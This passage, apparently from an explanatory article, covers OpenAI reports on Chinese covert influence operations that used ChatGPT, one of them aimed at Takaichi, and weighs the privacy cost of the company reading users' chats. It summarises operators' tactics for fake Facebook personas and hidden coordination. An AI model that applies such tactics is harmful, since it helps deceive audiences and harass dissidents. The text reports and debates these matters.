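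The operators knew about that weakness. One of the first group's work reports, about Facebook, recommended creating believable personas with daily lives, posting a mix of lifestyle, current affairs and professional content, and combining ordinary posts with paid advertising. It also recommended keeping backup accounts and separating accounts' activity so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. This was a much better plan than launching a new hashtag from new accounts, but the operation still found almost no audience. Gaining followers this way takes months, and the accounts have to survive that long.

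OpenAI mentions Japan only briefly in the June report. It recalls the Takaichi case as part of a broader pattern and notes that the "Tech and Tariffs" users also asked for content in Japanese. It does not say what that content was about, so nothing shows that they targeted Takaichi. As of early December 2026, no major AI company is known to have described a second Chinese operation against a Japanese politician.

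The user in the Takaichi case had described locally installed Chinese models, and OpenAI could not determine why either group used an American one. The operators may have thought the risk was small, since they lose little more than an account if they are banned.

### Reading users' chats

The false stories about stolen ChatGPT data played on a real concern. People tell chatbots private things, and OpenAI discovered the plan against Takaichi only because it had access to what a user had typed. The June report defends exposing covert operations but does not discuss other users' privacy.

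There is a good case for this kind of monitoring. The user described harassment of dissidents and their families, and some of those named had no other way to learn that an organised group was behind it. No outside researcher could have found the plan before it became public. A company that stores such messages and never looks at them would also leave its service open to the police forces that persecute its users.

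The case against this access is that it works on anyone. A dissident who pastes in a leaked police report for translation, or a novelist who asks for help with a fictional smear campaign, could look suspicious for a while. OpenAI publishes the cases in which it thinks it found an abuser, so readers cannot tell how many innocent people's chats its staff also read. The company says it looks for patterns instead of single requests. That should reduce mistakes, but it also means connecting what one person has written over weeks or months, which is more intrusive than checking a single message.

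Japan's intelligence law at least went through a parliamentary debate in which opponents could demand limits, while OpenAI sets its own limits. OpenAI could publish how many accounts its staff review and how many of those turn out to be harmless. This would make the effect on privacy easier to judge without exposing any investigation.

This kind of monitoring also misses operators who run open-weight models on their own machines. They keep their privacy, while ordinary ChatGPT users, few of whom could set up such a model, remain subject to review.
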